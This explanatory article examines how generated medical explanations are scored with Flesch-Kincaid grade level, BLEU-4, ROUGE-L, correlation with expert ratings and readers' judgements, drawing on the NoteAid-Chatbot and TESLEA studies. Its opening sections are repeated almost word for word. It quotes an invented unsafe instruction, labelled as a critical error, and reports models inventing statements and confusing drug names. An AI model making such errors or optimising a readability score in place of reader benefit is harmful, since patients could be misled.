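# Judging generated explanations with Flesch-Kincaid grade level, BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and expert ratings

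## What is compared when a generated explanation is scored

A generated explanation is a text in which a language model explains a finding, a decision or a piece of advice. In medicine, the reader is usually a patient, and the subject is a diagnosis, a test result or a treatment. Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers often judge explanations with scores that software can compute instantly. Three common ones are the Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL), BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. FKGL estimates reading difficulty, as a US school grade, from the length of sentences and words. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are overlap metrics, which measure how much wording a generated text shares with one written by a person. BLEU-4 counts shared runs of one to four words, while ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

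### The usual study

Suppose a patient's chest scan shows a blood clot. A clinician writes a short explanation of the result for the patient, and this text becomes the reference. Researchers give a language model the same scan report and ask it to explain the result in plain language. Its answer is the candidate. They repeat this for dozens or hundreds of cases, often with several models. Software computes the three scores for every candidate, and the researchers average each score by model. Clinicians then rate a sample of the candidates, on a short numerical scale or by marking errors. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical conversation systems, lists BLEU, ROUGE, Flesch-Kincaid grade level and human rating as measures in use. It also lists the newer language-model judge, a model that researchers prompt to do the rating.

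FKGL is calculated from the candidate alone, while BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L compare the candidate with the reference. None of the three uses the scan or its report as input, so BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L can reflect medical accuracy only through the reference, and FKGL does not reflect it at all. Only the clinician can compare the candidate with the report and with what is known about blood clots.

Three short texts, all invented, show why this matters.

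| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reference | Your scan shows a small clot in the left lung. Take the blood thinner twice a day and do not stop it without asking us. |
| Text A | We found a little clot in your left lung. Keep taking the blood thinner each morning and night unless we tell you to stop. |
| Text B | Your scan shows a small clot in the left lung. Take the blood thinner twice a day and stop it without asking us. |

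Text A has the same meaning as the reference in different words. Text B omits the words "do not" from the reference, which turns a warning into an instruction to stop treatment for a clot in the lung and tell nobody. This is a critical error, meaning one that could lead to harm if a patient acted on it. Any clinician would accept Text A and reject Text B, so a score used in place of a clinician's judgment should at least rank Text A above Text B.

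### A published case: NoteAid-Chatbot

*Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot that talks patients through their hospital discharge notes. It uses a small model, Meta's 3-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2. The team first trained the model on synthetic conversations between an educator and a patient, then used reinforcement learning (training by reward). In this second stage, the chatbot discussed a note with a simulated patient, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The simulated patient then took a multiple-choice test on the note, and the chatbot's reward was the share of correct answers.

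The team scored each model on 100 held-back synthetic notes by comparing its side of a conversation about each note with a stored conversation about the same note. The results for four of the seven models follow.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.014 | 0.108 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.023 | 0.128 | 10.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B after the first training stage | 0.033 | 0.127 | 7.6 |
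| NoteAid-Chatbot (both stages) | 0.153 | 0.325 | 7.2 |

NoteAid-Chatbot has the best score in every column, and Jang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helped it capture meaning. I don't think the overlap scores can support that conclusion, because the references differ from the usual design.

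## What is compared when a generated explanation is scored

A generated explanation is a text that a language model writes to help a reader understand a finding, a decision or a piece of advice. In medicine, the reader is usually a patient and the subject is a diagnosis, a test result or a treatment. Having clinicians rate explanations is expensive, so researchers rely on scores that software can compute quickly, most commonly the Flesch-Kincaid grade level (FKGL), BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L. FKGL estimates reading difficulty, as a US school grade, from the length of sentences and words. BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L are overlap metrics, which measure how much wording a generated text shares with a human-written one. BLEU-4 is based on shared runs of one to four words, and ROUGE-L on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

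### The usual study

Suppose a patient's chest scan has shown a blood clot. A clinician writes a short explanation of the result for the patient, and this text becomes the reference. The researchers give a language model the same scan report, ask it to explain the result in plain language, and keep its answer as the candidate. They repeat this for dozens or hundreds of cases, often with several models. Software computes the three scores for every candidate, and the researchers average each score by model. Then they ask clinicians to rate a sample of the candidates, on a short numerical scale or by marking errors. *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025), a survey of medical conversation systems, lists BLEU, ROUGE, FKGL and human rating among the measures in use, along with the newer language-model judge, a model prompted to do the rating.

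FKGL uses only the candidate, while BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L compare the candidate with the reference. None of the three uses the scan report or the scan itself, so BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L can reflect medical accuracy only through the reference, and FKGL cannot reflect it at all. Checking the candidate against the report and medical knowledge requires a clinician.

Three short texts, all invented, show why this matters.

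| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Reference | Your scan shows a small clot in the left lung. Take the blood thinner twice a day and do not stop it without asking us. |
| Text A | We found a little clot in your left lung. Keep taking the blood thinner each morning and night unless we tell you to stop. |
| Text B | Your scan shows a small clot in the left lung. Take the blood thinner twice a day and stop it without asking us. |

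Text A has the same meaning as the reference in different words. Text B omits the words "do not" from the reference, which turns a warning into an instruction to do the dangerous thing. A patient who followed it would stop treatment for a clot in the lung and tell nobody. This is a critical error, meaning one that could lead to harm if a patient acted on it. Any clinician would accept Text A and reject Text B, so a score used in place of a clinician's judgment should at least rank Text A higher.

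### A published case: NoteAid-Chatbot

In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot that talks patients through their hospital discharge notes. It uses a small model from the LLaMA 3.2 family, with 3 billion parameters. The team first trained the model on synthetic conversations between an educator and a patient, then used reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. In this second stage, the chatbot discussed a note with a patient simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The simulated patient then took a multiple-choice test on the note, and the chatbot's reward was the share of questions the patient answered correctly.

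To score the result, the team held back 100 synthetic notes, ran a conversation about each one with each model, and compared the model's side with a stored conversation about the same note. The results for four of the seven models are below.

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.014 | 0.108 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.023 | 0.128 | 10.7 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B, first training stage only | 0.033 | 0.127 | 7.6 |
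| NoteAid-Chatbot, both stages | 0.153 | 0.325 | 7.2 |

NoteAid-Chatbot leads in every column, and Jang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helped it to capture meaning. The overlap scores are weak support for that, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, not a clinician as is usual. A high BLEU here therefore means similarity to a conversation that GPT-4o-mini generated. GPT-4o-mini itself scored only 0.023 against these references when it had to hold the conversation turn by turn. That low score probably reflects the many ways to word a conversation about the same note more than it reflects poor explanations.

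The winning model's replies give more reason for caution. One begins "One thing definitely worth keeping track of isn't feeling fatigued anymore quickly enough". In another conversation, the chatbot asked why methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, was missing from the discharge note. The note instead listed methadone, an opioid with a similar name. The simulated patient accepted the mistake and answered that it seemed to remember stopping methotrexate because of side effects. A reader could not detect either problem from the model's mean BLEU of 0.153 or its grade level of 7.2.

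Jang and colleagues also tested the chatbot with 13 students who played patients. Each student spent 15 minutes in a text chat with a non-expert educator, an expert or the chatbot, without knowing which, and then took a comprehension test on the note. The five students with non-experts averaged 0.650, the four with the chatbot 0.719 and the four with the expert 0.750. If each student answered eight questions (students were told to expect eight to ten), the gap between the chatbot and expert groups is one answer out of 32. The team thought the groups were too small for a significance test.

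A comprehension test is in one respect better evidence than a clinician's opinion, because it shows what readers understood. But the paper includes very few expert ratings. GPT-4o-mini judged the conversations, and the paper compares its scores with an expert's for only one conversation. The two scores matched on three of six criteria. On how well the chatbot responded to emotions, GPT-4o-mini gave 3 out of 5 and the expert gave 5.

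### Qualities that can come apart

An explanation can be good in some ways and not others. It is correct if what it says is true of the patient, complete if it leaves out nothing the patient needs, understandable if its intended reader can follow it, and safe to act on if a patient who does exactly what it says comes to no harm. Most of Text B is correct, and it is as easy to understand as the reference, but it is not safe. An explanation can also be unsafe without saying anything false. "Take the blood thinner twice a day" is correct, but the patient may come to harm if the explanation doesn't mention stopping.

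Faithfulness is a further quality, and it arises only when a model explains its own output. Suppose a model reads the scan, reports a clot and gives its reasons. The explanation is faithful if those reasons are what actually led to the report. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, separate this from plausibility with a thought experiment. Take a system whose explanation is both faithful and convincing, and swap the system for another that reaches its decisions differently, while leaving the explanation as it was. Readers find it just as convincing as before, and it is now unfaithful. No score that looks only at the text can register the change. (Medical writers also use "faithful" for a text whose source supports its statements. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*,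 do so. That sense belongs with correctness.)

Understanding is also hard to measure because it depends on the reader. Schuff and colleagues point out that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. They also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people rated one of two decision aids as more helpful but performed better with the other. Testing what a patient understood therefore gives stronger evidence than asking whether the explanation was clear.

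Each of the three scores was originally designed for a narrower purpose. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) developed the grade-level formula for enlisted US Navy personnel. The formula captures only the part of a text's understandability that shows in sentence and word length. McKinney and colleagues note that readability formulas measure form, and that a readable passage can still be wrong.

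BLEU was introduced in 2002 to measure how close a machine translation is to a human translation of the same sentence. ROUGE was designed for summaries. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin compared machine summaries with "ideal" ones written by people, and checked the scores against human judgements of how much of a manual summary's content the machine summary covered. This is closest to measuring completeness, relative to the reference. Using these scores to judge correctness assumes that a text worded like a correct one is probably correct too. Flesch-Kincaid, BLEU and ROUGE were not designed to detect danger or test faithfulness. According to *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, a summary with a high ROUGE score may still omit critical negative findings or contain invented facts, while two clinically identical statements can score very low when compared with each other.

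### Correlation, for single texts and for whole systems

A score may still be useful for a purpose it wasn't designed for. To test this, researchers compute the correlation between the automatic scores and human ratings of the same texts. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the two rise and fall together, with zero meaning no such relationship. Three versions of it are common.

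Pearson's *r* asks how well a straight line fits. With $x_i$ for the automatic score of text *i* and $y_i$ for its human rating, and bars for averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Spearman's ρ uses only the texts' ranks by score and by rating, ignoring the distances between values. If $d_i$ is the difference between a text's two ranks and there are *n* texts without ties, $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d_i^2 / (n(n^2-1))$. Kendall's τ is based on how often score and rating agree on which text in a pair is better. Without ties, it is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Ratings on a five-point scale produce many ties, which a variant called τ-b corrects for.

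The choice of correlation coefficient can change the result considerably. Suppose four invented texts have automatic scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and expert ratings of 1, 2, 4 and 3. Ranking the texts by score or by rating gives the same order except that the last two are swapped. Kendall's τ is 0.67, because five of the six pairs agree, and Spearman's ρ is 0.80. Pearson's *r* is only 0.47, because the text with by far the highest score got the second-best rating. A high value on any of the three does not mean that the scores equal the ratings, since a judge who always marks two points lower than the experts correlates with them perfectly.

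The choice of numbers to put into the formula matters at least as much as the formula itself. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels. At the system level, researchers average each model's scores and ratings over all cases, then correlate these pairs of averages across models. This tests whether the metric ranks models as people do. There are two main options for single texts. At the input level, researchers correlate scores and ratings across the different models' texts for each case, then average the correlations over cases. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) calls this the "sample level". At the item level, they correlate scores and ratings across each model's texts for different cases, then average the correlations over models. The item level is the relevant one for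 a hospital that has already chosen its model and wants to know which of today's explanations need a second look.

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers first validated each common metric, and reports that they validated BLEU and ROUGE on system averages. One of Lin's tests covered 12 summarisation systems with 149 judged summaries each, so every point in the correlation was a mean over 149 texts. Averaging over that many texts cancels out most chance differences in wording. A reworded but correct text like Text A barely lowers a system's average if its other texts happen to be closer to their references.

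Errors in a metric's scores can't average out when only one text is scored, so the metric may match human ratings much less closely than it does when whole systems are compared. Gao and colleagues tested 32 metrics on six collections of human ratings, covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data. On average, BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.52 at the system level and −0.01 at the item level, while ROUGE-L's was 0.53 and −0.03. Noise in the ratings can't fully explain the low item-level correlations, because GPT-4 Turbo as a judge reached between 0.31 and 0.39 at the item level on the same collections. None of these texts was medical, so the exact numbers may not carry over to explanations for patients.

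Studies of medical explanations often have data on too few systems to assess a metric at the system level. With two models, a straight line always fits the two points, so Pearson's *r* is 1 or −1 regardless of how good the metric is. The NoteAid-Chatbot evaluation has automatic scores for seven models, but students used only one of them, so no correlation can be computed.

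## How the Flesch-Kincaid grade level is computed and what can move it

FKGL needs only three counts from a text: its words, its sentences and its syllables. The formula is

$$\text{FKGL} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Increasing the average sentence length by one word raises the grade by 0.39. One extra syllable in every ten words raises it by 1.18, about as much as three more words per sentence. The scale has no upper limit, and its minimum is −3.4, the grade of a text in which every sentence is a single one-syllable word.

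The three texts about the lung clot are short enough to score by hand. The reference averages 12.5 words per sentence and 1.12 syllables per word, which gives a grade of 2.5.

| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25 | 2 | 28 | 2.5 |
| Text A (safe paraphrase) | 24 | 2 | 29 | 3.3 |
| Text B ("do not" missing) | 23 | 2 | 26 | 2.2 |

All three are very easy by this measure. Text B scores as the easiest because its second sentence leaves out "do not" and is two words shorter. A researcher who chose between Text A and Text B on grade level alone would pick Text B, which tells the patient to stop treatment.

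Word order doesn't affect the grade either. "Lung left the in clot small a shows scan your" has the same ten words and ten syllables as the first sentence of the reference. Reversing the words in both sentences turns the reference into gibberish but leaves its grade at 2.5.

### How the Navy arrived at the numbers

The two inputs, sentence length and syllables, come from Rudolf Flesch's Reading Ease formula of 1948. Higher Reading Ease scores mean easier texts, and users had to look up the matching school grade in a table. Kincaid and colleagues wanted a formula that gave the grade directly and suited the Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the people who used them.

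In the autumn of 1974 they tested 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools. Most had recently left high school and had served for less than six months. Each first took the comprehension part of a standard reading test, which gave their reading ability as a school grade. Each then took cloze tests on nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals, on subjects such as saluting, rope and preheating metal for welding. The passages averaged 170 words, and the sailors had to fill in every fifth word, which was missing. Only the exact word counted as correct, although the team forgave minor misspellings.

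The team gave a passage grade 8, for example, if half of the sailors who read at an eighth-grade level filled in at least 35 per cent of its gaps correctly. Earlier research had found that 35 to 40 per cent on a cloze test was comparable to 75 per cent on a multiple-choice test. Half of the readers at a given level could still fall short, so the grade never meant that everyone at that level would understand the text. The school grades came from the reading test, and no schoolchildren took part.

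Finally, the team used multiple regression to find the weights that best predict each passage's measured grade from its words per sentence and syllables per word. Those weights are the 0.39 and 11.8 in the formula.

Kincaid and colleagues describe readability formulas as accurate to within one grade level, but their own results look worse. FKGL misses the measured grade by more than one grade for 13 of the 18 passages, and by 2.1 grades on average. It gives 9.3 for the passage on when to salute, which had a measured grade of 5.8, and 11.8 for the passage on rope, which had a measured grade of 16.1. Across all 18 passages, the correlation between formula and measured grades is about 0.75. The team fitted the formula to these same passages, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

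The new formula rated the passages about a grade lower than the older formulas had. Kincaid and colleagues thought this was partly because the sailors they tested knew the vocabulary of Navy manuals. A patient who has just learned of a first blood clot doesn't have that familiarity with medical vocabulary, so FKGL may understate how hard a medical text is for someone new to the subject.

### The sixth- to eighth-grade target

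The American Medical Association and the US National Institutes of Health recommend that material for patients stay at or below a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, according to Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*. American pupils in those grades are about 11 to 14 years old. The reasoning, like the Navy's, is that a text should not require more reading skill than its readers have. The advice concerns people's reading ability, and researchers turn it into a pass mark by applying a formula, very often FKGL. The formula missed by an average of two grades on the Navy passages, so a score of 7.6 or 8.4 does not clearly show whether an explanation meets the eighth-grade limit.

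Prabha and colleagues compared four versions of a system that answers patients' questions after surgery, all built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 150 questions, the unmodified version had a mean grade level of 9.7. The version trained further on experts' answers averaged 11.3, the one that retrieved passages from patient-education material before answering averaged 11.8, and the one that combined both methods averaged 10.6. None met the target on average.

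The adapted versions looked harder to read partly because their answers to emergency and off-topic questions contained standard safety wording. On the 100 routine questions, the unmodified and combined versions both averaged grade 10.5, but the unmodified version's answers averaged 609 words and the combined version's 181. FKGL does not measure a text's total length, so the equal grades don't show that the unmodified version gives a patient more than three times as much to read.

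Grades for single answers ranged from 0.0 to 33.5. Some answers were only five or seven words long, and one more syllable in a five-word answer adds 2.4 grades. A text with 1.7 syllables per word reaches 33.5 only if its sentences average about 74 words. A long list without full stops can produce an average that high. The team pasted every answer into an online calculator unedited, with its original layout.

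### Changes that move the grade without helping the reader

The simplest such change is to add full stops. Splitting the second sentence of the reference into "Take the blood thinner twice. A day and do not stop it without asking us." makes the instruction harder to follow but lowers the grade from 2.5 to 0.9. A sensible split, after "day" and with the "and" removed, lowers it to 0.8, so the two splits get nearly the same grade.

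Kincaid and colleagues knew of this weakness. They acknowledged that a 1972 Army formula, which used only a measure of word difficulty, had an advantage because word length is much harder to manipulate than sentence length, which anyone can reduce by cutting sentences in two. They kept sentence length because it improved prediction. In a related formula that they fitted to the same passages, adding sentence length raised the correlation with the measured grades from 0.65 to 0.75.

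Lists cause a similar problem, even when nobody is trying to lower the grade. Take a warning that begins "Call us at once if you have" and continues with four bullet points: "chest pain", "trouble breathing", "a swollen leg" and "blood when you cough". It has 18 words and 21 syllables. If a program ends sentences only at full stops, the whole warning is one sentence and the grade is 5.2. If it also ends a sentence at every line break, there are five sentences and the grade is −0.4. Chatbot answers often contain many bullet points, so two teams could score identical answers several grades apart. Studies that report FKGL should therefore name the software and describe how it handled lists.

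Syllable counts also vary. Some programs look words up in a pronouncing dictionary, while others count groups of vowel letters. The second method finds two syllables each in "take" and "twice" unless the program has a rule for silent letters. Those two errors alone raise the reference from grade 2.5 to 3.4. The method also undercounts some words, such as "diarrhea", which has four syllables but only two groups of vowels. Drug names are a particular risk because a general dictionary probably lacks many of them. Hand counts vary too. Kincaid and colleagues cite a study in which repeated scorings of the same texts with the older Flesch formula had a reliability of only 0.79, compared with 0.99 for a formula based on characters.

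Medical terms raise the grade even when the patient needs them. Replacing "Take the blood thinner" with "Take rivaroxaban" in the reference would raise its grade from 2.5 to 3.8, although rivaroxaban may be the name on the patient's box of tablets. The formula counts a term every time it appears, even after the reader has learned it. Kincaid and colleagues expected repeated technical words to inflate the grade of Navy texts for the same reason.

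Short jargon can lower the grade even when it makes a text harder to understand. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, point out that "ptosis", the medical word for a drooping eyelid, can score as easier than "congratulations" because it has fewer syllables. "You have ptosis" gets grade 1.3, while the plainer "You have a drooping eyelid" gets 2.9.

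Explaining terms can also raise the grade level. Ayadi and colleagues had three language models summarise 500 artificial menstrual-health records for patients. The mean grade was 8.55 when the prompt only asked for simple language. It rose to 10.61 when the prompt told the models to make only claims the record supported and to express uncertainty where the evidence was weak, and to 11.01 when the team also supplied everyday definitions of medical terms.

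Ayadi and colleagues attribute the last rise mainly to the larger number of medical terms. That is doubtful, because FKGL is an average over words, and the summaries with definitions contained slightly fewer medical terms per 100 words than those without. Either the medical terms or the words around them were longer.

### An experiment with random full stops

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, measured how far crude edits could move the score. They took the output of five programs that simplify sentences from news articles and damaged it in six ways, such as inserting a full stop at a random place or replacing the longest word with "the". They applied each edit to 10 to 100 per cent of the sentences and averaged the results over 100 runs. Besides FKGL, they computed BLEU and SARI, a simplification score that compares the output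 with both the original sentence and human simplifications of it.

The results for a program called Dress-Ls, with every sentence edited, were as follows.

| Edit | FKGL | BLEU | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.02 | 0.237 | 0.363 |
| Random full stop | 1.42 | 0.195 | 0.361 |
| Longest word becomes "the" | 3.62 | 0.205 | 0.362 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.171 | 0.360 |

Inserting full stops at random lowered the text from fifth-grade level to first-grade level, while BLEU fell by less than a fifth and SARI hardly changed. Far fewer full stops were enough to change the ranking of the programs. The unedited output of a competitor, Hybrid, had a grade of 4.78, which was lower than that of Dress-Ls. Adding a random full stop to one sentence in ten lowered the Dress-Ls grade to 4.54, putting it in first place, and reduced its BLEU by 0.004.

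Developers are unlikely to add full stops just to lower the grade. Tanprasert and Kauchak worry more about accidental gains, because a program that tends to split sentences will get lower grades whether or not the splits help readers. They also note that the formula's developers worked with human-written texts, which were mostly free of errors. Generated text sometimes isn't, as NoteAid-Chatbot's garbled replies showed.

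### Training a model to lower its grade

A developer can also use the grade to train a model. *Medical Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning (TESLEA)* (Phatak, Savage and colleagues, 2022) did this with BART, a language model. The data came from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Each review has a technical abstract and a plain-language summary by its authors, and the summaries served as references.

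The team first trained BART on pairs of abstracts and summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a three-part reward. The first part measured how close the output was in meaning to the reference by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The second favoured common words over rare ones. The third compared the FKGL of the output with that of the reference and gave a higher reward for a lower grade.

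On the test set, the technical abstracts had a mean grade of 14.42 and the human plain-language summaries 13.11. BART after the first stage scored 13.45, and the finished model, TESLEA, scored 11.84. (The paper prints the formula with weights of 0.38 and 1.8. This is presumably a misprint, because with those weights an abstract would need sentences of about 70 words to reach grade 14.)

Phatak and colleagues conclude that TESLEA's text is more readable than the human summaries. They also attribute its low FKGL to the use of FKGL in the reward, which undercuts that conclusion. When a model has been trained on FKGL, a low score shows that the training worked, but showing that readers benefit requires other evidence. Jang and colleagues' NoteAid-Chatbot avoids this problem because its reward did not include FKGL.

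Other results for TESLEA were mixed. In a sample of 50 texts, its output averaged 131 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 270 for the human summaries, so it may have left out a lot. It also made up statements such as "The evidence is current up to" a certain date. Cochrane's summaries often contain that sentence but the abstracts do not, so the model had learned to add it without having the information. Three experts rated 51 of its texts on a five-point scale, giving averages of 4.34 for fluency and 3.78 for factual accuracy. They did not rate the human summaries, so the ratings cannot be used to compare the two.

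### Why the subject of a text affects its grade

Grades also depend on what a text is about. Ehara examined this mathematically in *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026), using a topic model, which is a simplified account of how texts arise. Each topic assigns probabilities to words, so "artery" is likely in a cardiology topic and "rash" in a dermatology topic. A document mixes topics in fixed proportions, and the model draws each word at random from that mixture. Ehara adds an end-of-sentence marker to the vocabulary, and the model draws it in the same way as a word.

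Let $e$ be the probability that the next item is a sentence end, and $\sigma$ the average number of syllables per item, with sentence ends counting as zero. A long text of $N$ items then contains about $eN$ sentences, $(1-e)N$ words and $\sigma N$ syllables. Putting these into the formula gives the value that FKGL approaches as the text grows:

$$\text{FKGL} \to 0.39 \times \frac{1-e}{e} + 11.8 \times \frac{\sigma}{1-e} - 15.59$$

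In the standard type of topic model, $e$ and $\sigma$ are averages of the topics' own values, weighted by the topic proportions. Once the topics are fixed, the limit depends only on the document's topic proportions.

A text's grade is therefore not the average of its parts' grades. Suppose half of a leaflet gives everyday advice in sentences of 10 words, with 1.3 syllables per word, and the other half describes a procedure in sentences of 25 words, with 1.7 syllables per word. Scored separately, the halves get about 3.7 and 14.2, which average 8.9. The whole leaflet gets 7.7, which meets an eighth-grade target even though half of it is at college level.

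The word "only" in Ehara's title depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that words are drawn independently, which is not how real writers work, although Ehara shows that the limit still holds under some kinds of dependence. The least natural assumption is that sentence ends come from the same mixture as the words. "Topic" also means more here than subject matter, because the model does not represent genre or style separately, so their effects are included in the topic proportions. The result applies to long texts. Ehara's formula for the random variation in the score was accurate to about 3 per cent at 1,600 items, but its estimates were clearly too low at 200 or fewer, and many explanations for patients are that short.

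Ehara also tested the idea on two collections of real texts, the Brown corpus (500 American texts of about 2,000 words each) and the written part of the British National Corpus (3,021 texts, most of them much longer). A topic model estimated each document's topic mixture from the content words in its first half. This mixture predicted the FKGL of the second half with a correlation of 0.779 for the Brown corpus and 0.884 for the British one. A much simpler predictor, the average number of syllables in the first half's content words, did about as well for the Brown corpus (0.784) and slightly worse for the British one (0.845).

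None of this proves that FKGL fails to measure difficulty. Ehara collected no judgements from readers and notes that a subject's vocabulary may really make it harder to read. In studies of explanations, though, comparisons between models are fairer when the models explain the same cases. If one model explains skin conditions at grade 8 and another explains heart conditions at grade 10, the difference may come from the conditions.

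### Whether more formulas help

Many studies report several readability formulas side by side. Ayadi and colleagues computed three that give a school grade: FKGL, the Automated Readability Index (ARI) and SMOG. ARI uses characters per word instead of syllables per word, and SMOG counts words of three or more syllables. Over their 4,500 summaries, every pair of formulas correlated at 0.87 or above. In 1975, Kincaid and colleagues found similarly high correlations, between 0.80 and 0.90, among their three refitted formulas.

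The agreement is expected, since all of these formulas combine sentence length with some measure of long words. Random full stops or miscounted bullet points would distort them all in the same direction, so three low grades are hardly better evidence than one.

Even highly correlated formulas can give different results on whether a text meets a grade limit or which of two close models ranks higher. The summaries that GPT-4o wrote from the plain request averaged 7.4 on FKGL and 8.4 on ARI, so they met an eighth-grade limit on FKGL but not on ARI. In the study by Phatak and colleagues, TESLEA scored better than a rival model on FKGL (11.84 to 11.97) but worse on ARI (13.82 to 13.73). A team that computes several formulas and reports only the most flattering one can improve its reported score by a grade, so it should choose its formula before seeing the results.

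A measure adds more information when its inputs differ from those of FKGL. For example, the Dale-Chall formula checks words against a list of familiar ones, so it can detect short jargon that FKGL misses. Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend dropping the combined grade and reporting its components, average sentence length and average syllables per word, along with the share of sentences that a program has split.

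Their own data show the benefit. Dress-Ls and Hybrid had similar grades, 5.02 and 4.78, but Hybrid's sentences were shorter (an average of 12.4 words, compared with 14.4 for Dress-Ls) and its words were longer (1.33 syllables, compared with 1.28). The original sentences averaged 23 words and Hybrid did not split any of them, so it must have shortened them by leaving words out.

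## Whether a lower grade level means a better explanation

Studies that report FKGL usually treat a lower grade as a better result. *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of how language models explain diagnoses to different patients, states that lower grade levels improve comprehension, so FKGL and four similar formulas can measure how understandable an explanation is. If that is right, readers should find texts with lower grade levels easier to understand. If "better" means more than "easier", experts should also rate these texts at least as highly as other texts.

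### What readers found easy

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested the formulas on plain-language summaries, which explain scientific papers to people outside the field. FKGL was the most popular readability measure in the 18 computational-linguistics papers they reviewed on such summaries, but they knew of no earlier comparison with readers' judgements of them.

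Their comparison used ratings that August and colleagues had collected for 60 summaries of 10 papers. Experts had written two of the six summaries for each paper, and GPT-3 had written the other four. Paid online workers rated how easy each summary was to read, from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest). Because a higher grade means a harder text, Cachola and colleagues reversed the sign of the grade. A positive correlation below therefore means that summaries with lower grades tended to be rated easier to read.

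| Score | Pearson's *r* | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| FKGL | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Automated Readability Index | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Coleman-Liau (letters per word, sentence length) | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Dale-Chall (list of familiar words, sentence length) | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Five language-model judges | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.44 |

FKGL has a Pearson correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, so it accounts for less than 3 per cent of their variation. But the sample has only 60 texts, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.10 to 0.40, so FKGL could be useless here or moderately useful. Two thirds of the individual ratings were 4 or 5, so the formulas also had few real differences to predict. Four of the five language-model judges beat FKGL by a statistically significant margin, but none significantly beat Dale-Chall or Coleman-Liau.

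The judges' figures come from a prompt with an instruction not to use readability formulas. Under a simpler prompt without that instruction, the models sometimes tried to calculate FKGL instead of judging the text, although the best still reached 0.59.

One summary in the collection describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS). Readers gave it an average of 4.05 out of 5, yet its FKGL is 13.9, which is college level. Cachola and colleagues think its medical vocabulary explains the high grade level, and point out that the summary defines ARDS as "a very serious lung disease".

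The opening sentence shows how much such help raises the grade. Counted by hand, it has 27 words and 50 syllables, which gives a grade of 16.8. Removing the definition lowers the grade to 15.0, and removing the full name as well, leaving only "ARDS", lowers it to 11.1. Each cut improves the grade but leaves a lay reader knowing less about the disease.

### Why the agreement varies so much

FKGL did much better on some of the five collections examined in *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025). That paper used Kendall's τ-b, so the figure to compare with its results is Cachola and colleagues' 0.08, not 0.16.

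In four of the collections, a higher label means a harder text, so a positive correlation with FKGL means agreement. The fifth, CLEAR, scores how easy a text is, so the −0.36 that Belem and colleagues report for it also means agreement. The table below reverses the signs for CLEAR so that positive means agreement in every row. The answers to "why" questions come from *ELI-Why* (2025), a benchmark of explanations written for different levels of education.

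| Collection | Where the difficulty level comes from | FKGL | Sentence length alone | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of 10 scientific papers | A science writer's three levels | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| CLEAR: literary and factual excerpts | People's choices between pairs of texts | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions | Majority vote of three raters | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
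| Hand-curated answers to "why" questions | Three educational levels | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| ScienceQA: school lessons and solutions | School grade, 1 to 12 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.60 |

The weak result in the first row helps explain what Cachola and colleagues found, but it does not independently confirm it, because those summaries also come from August and colleagues. In this collection, the harder versions had, if anything, slightly shorter sentences. The number of words with three or more syllables rose with difficulty (0.31), so the two components of FKGL tended to offset each other.

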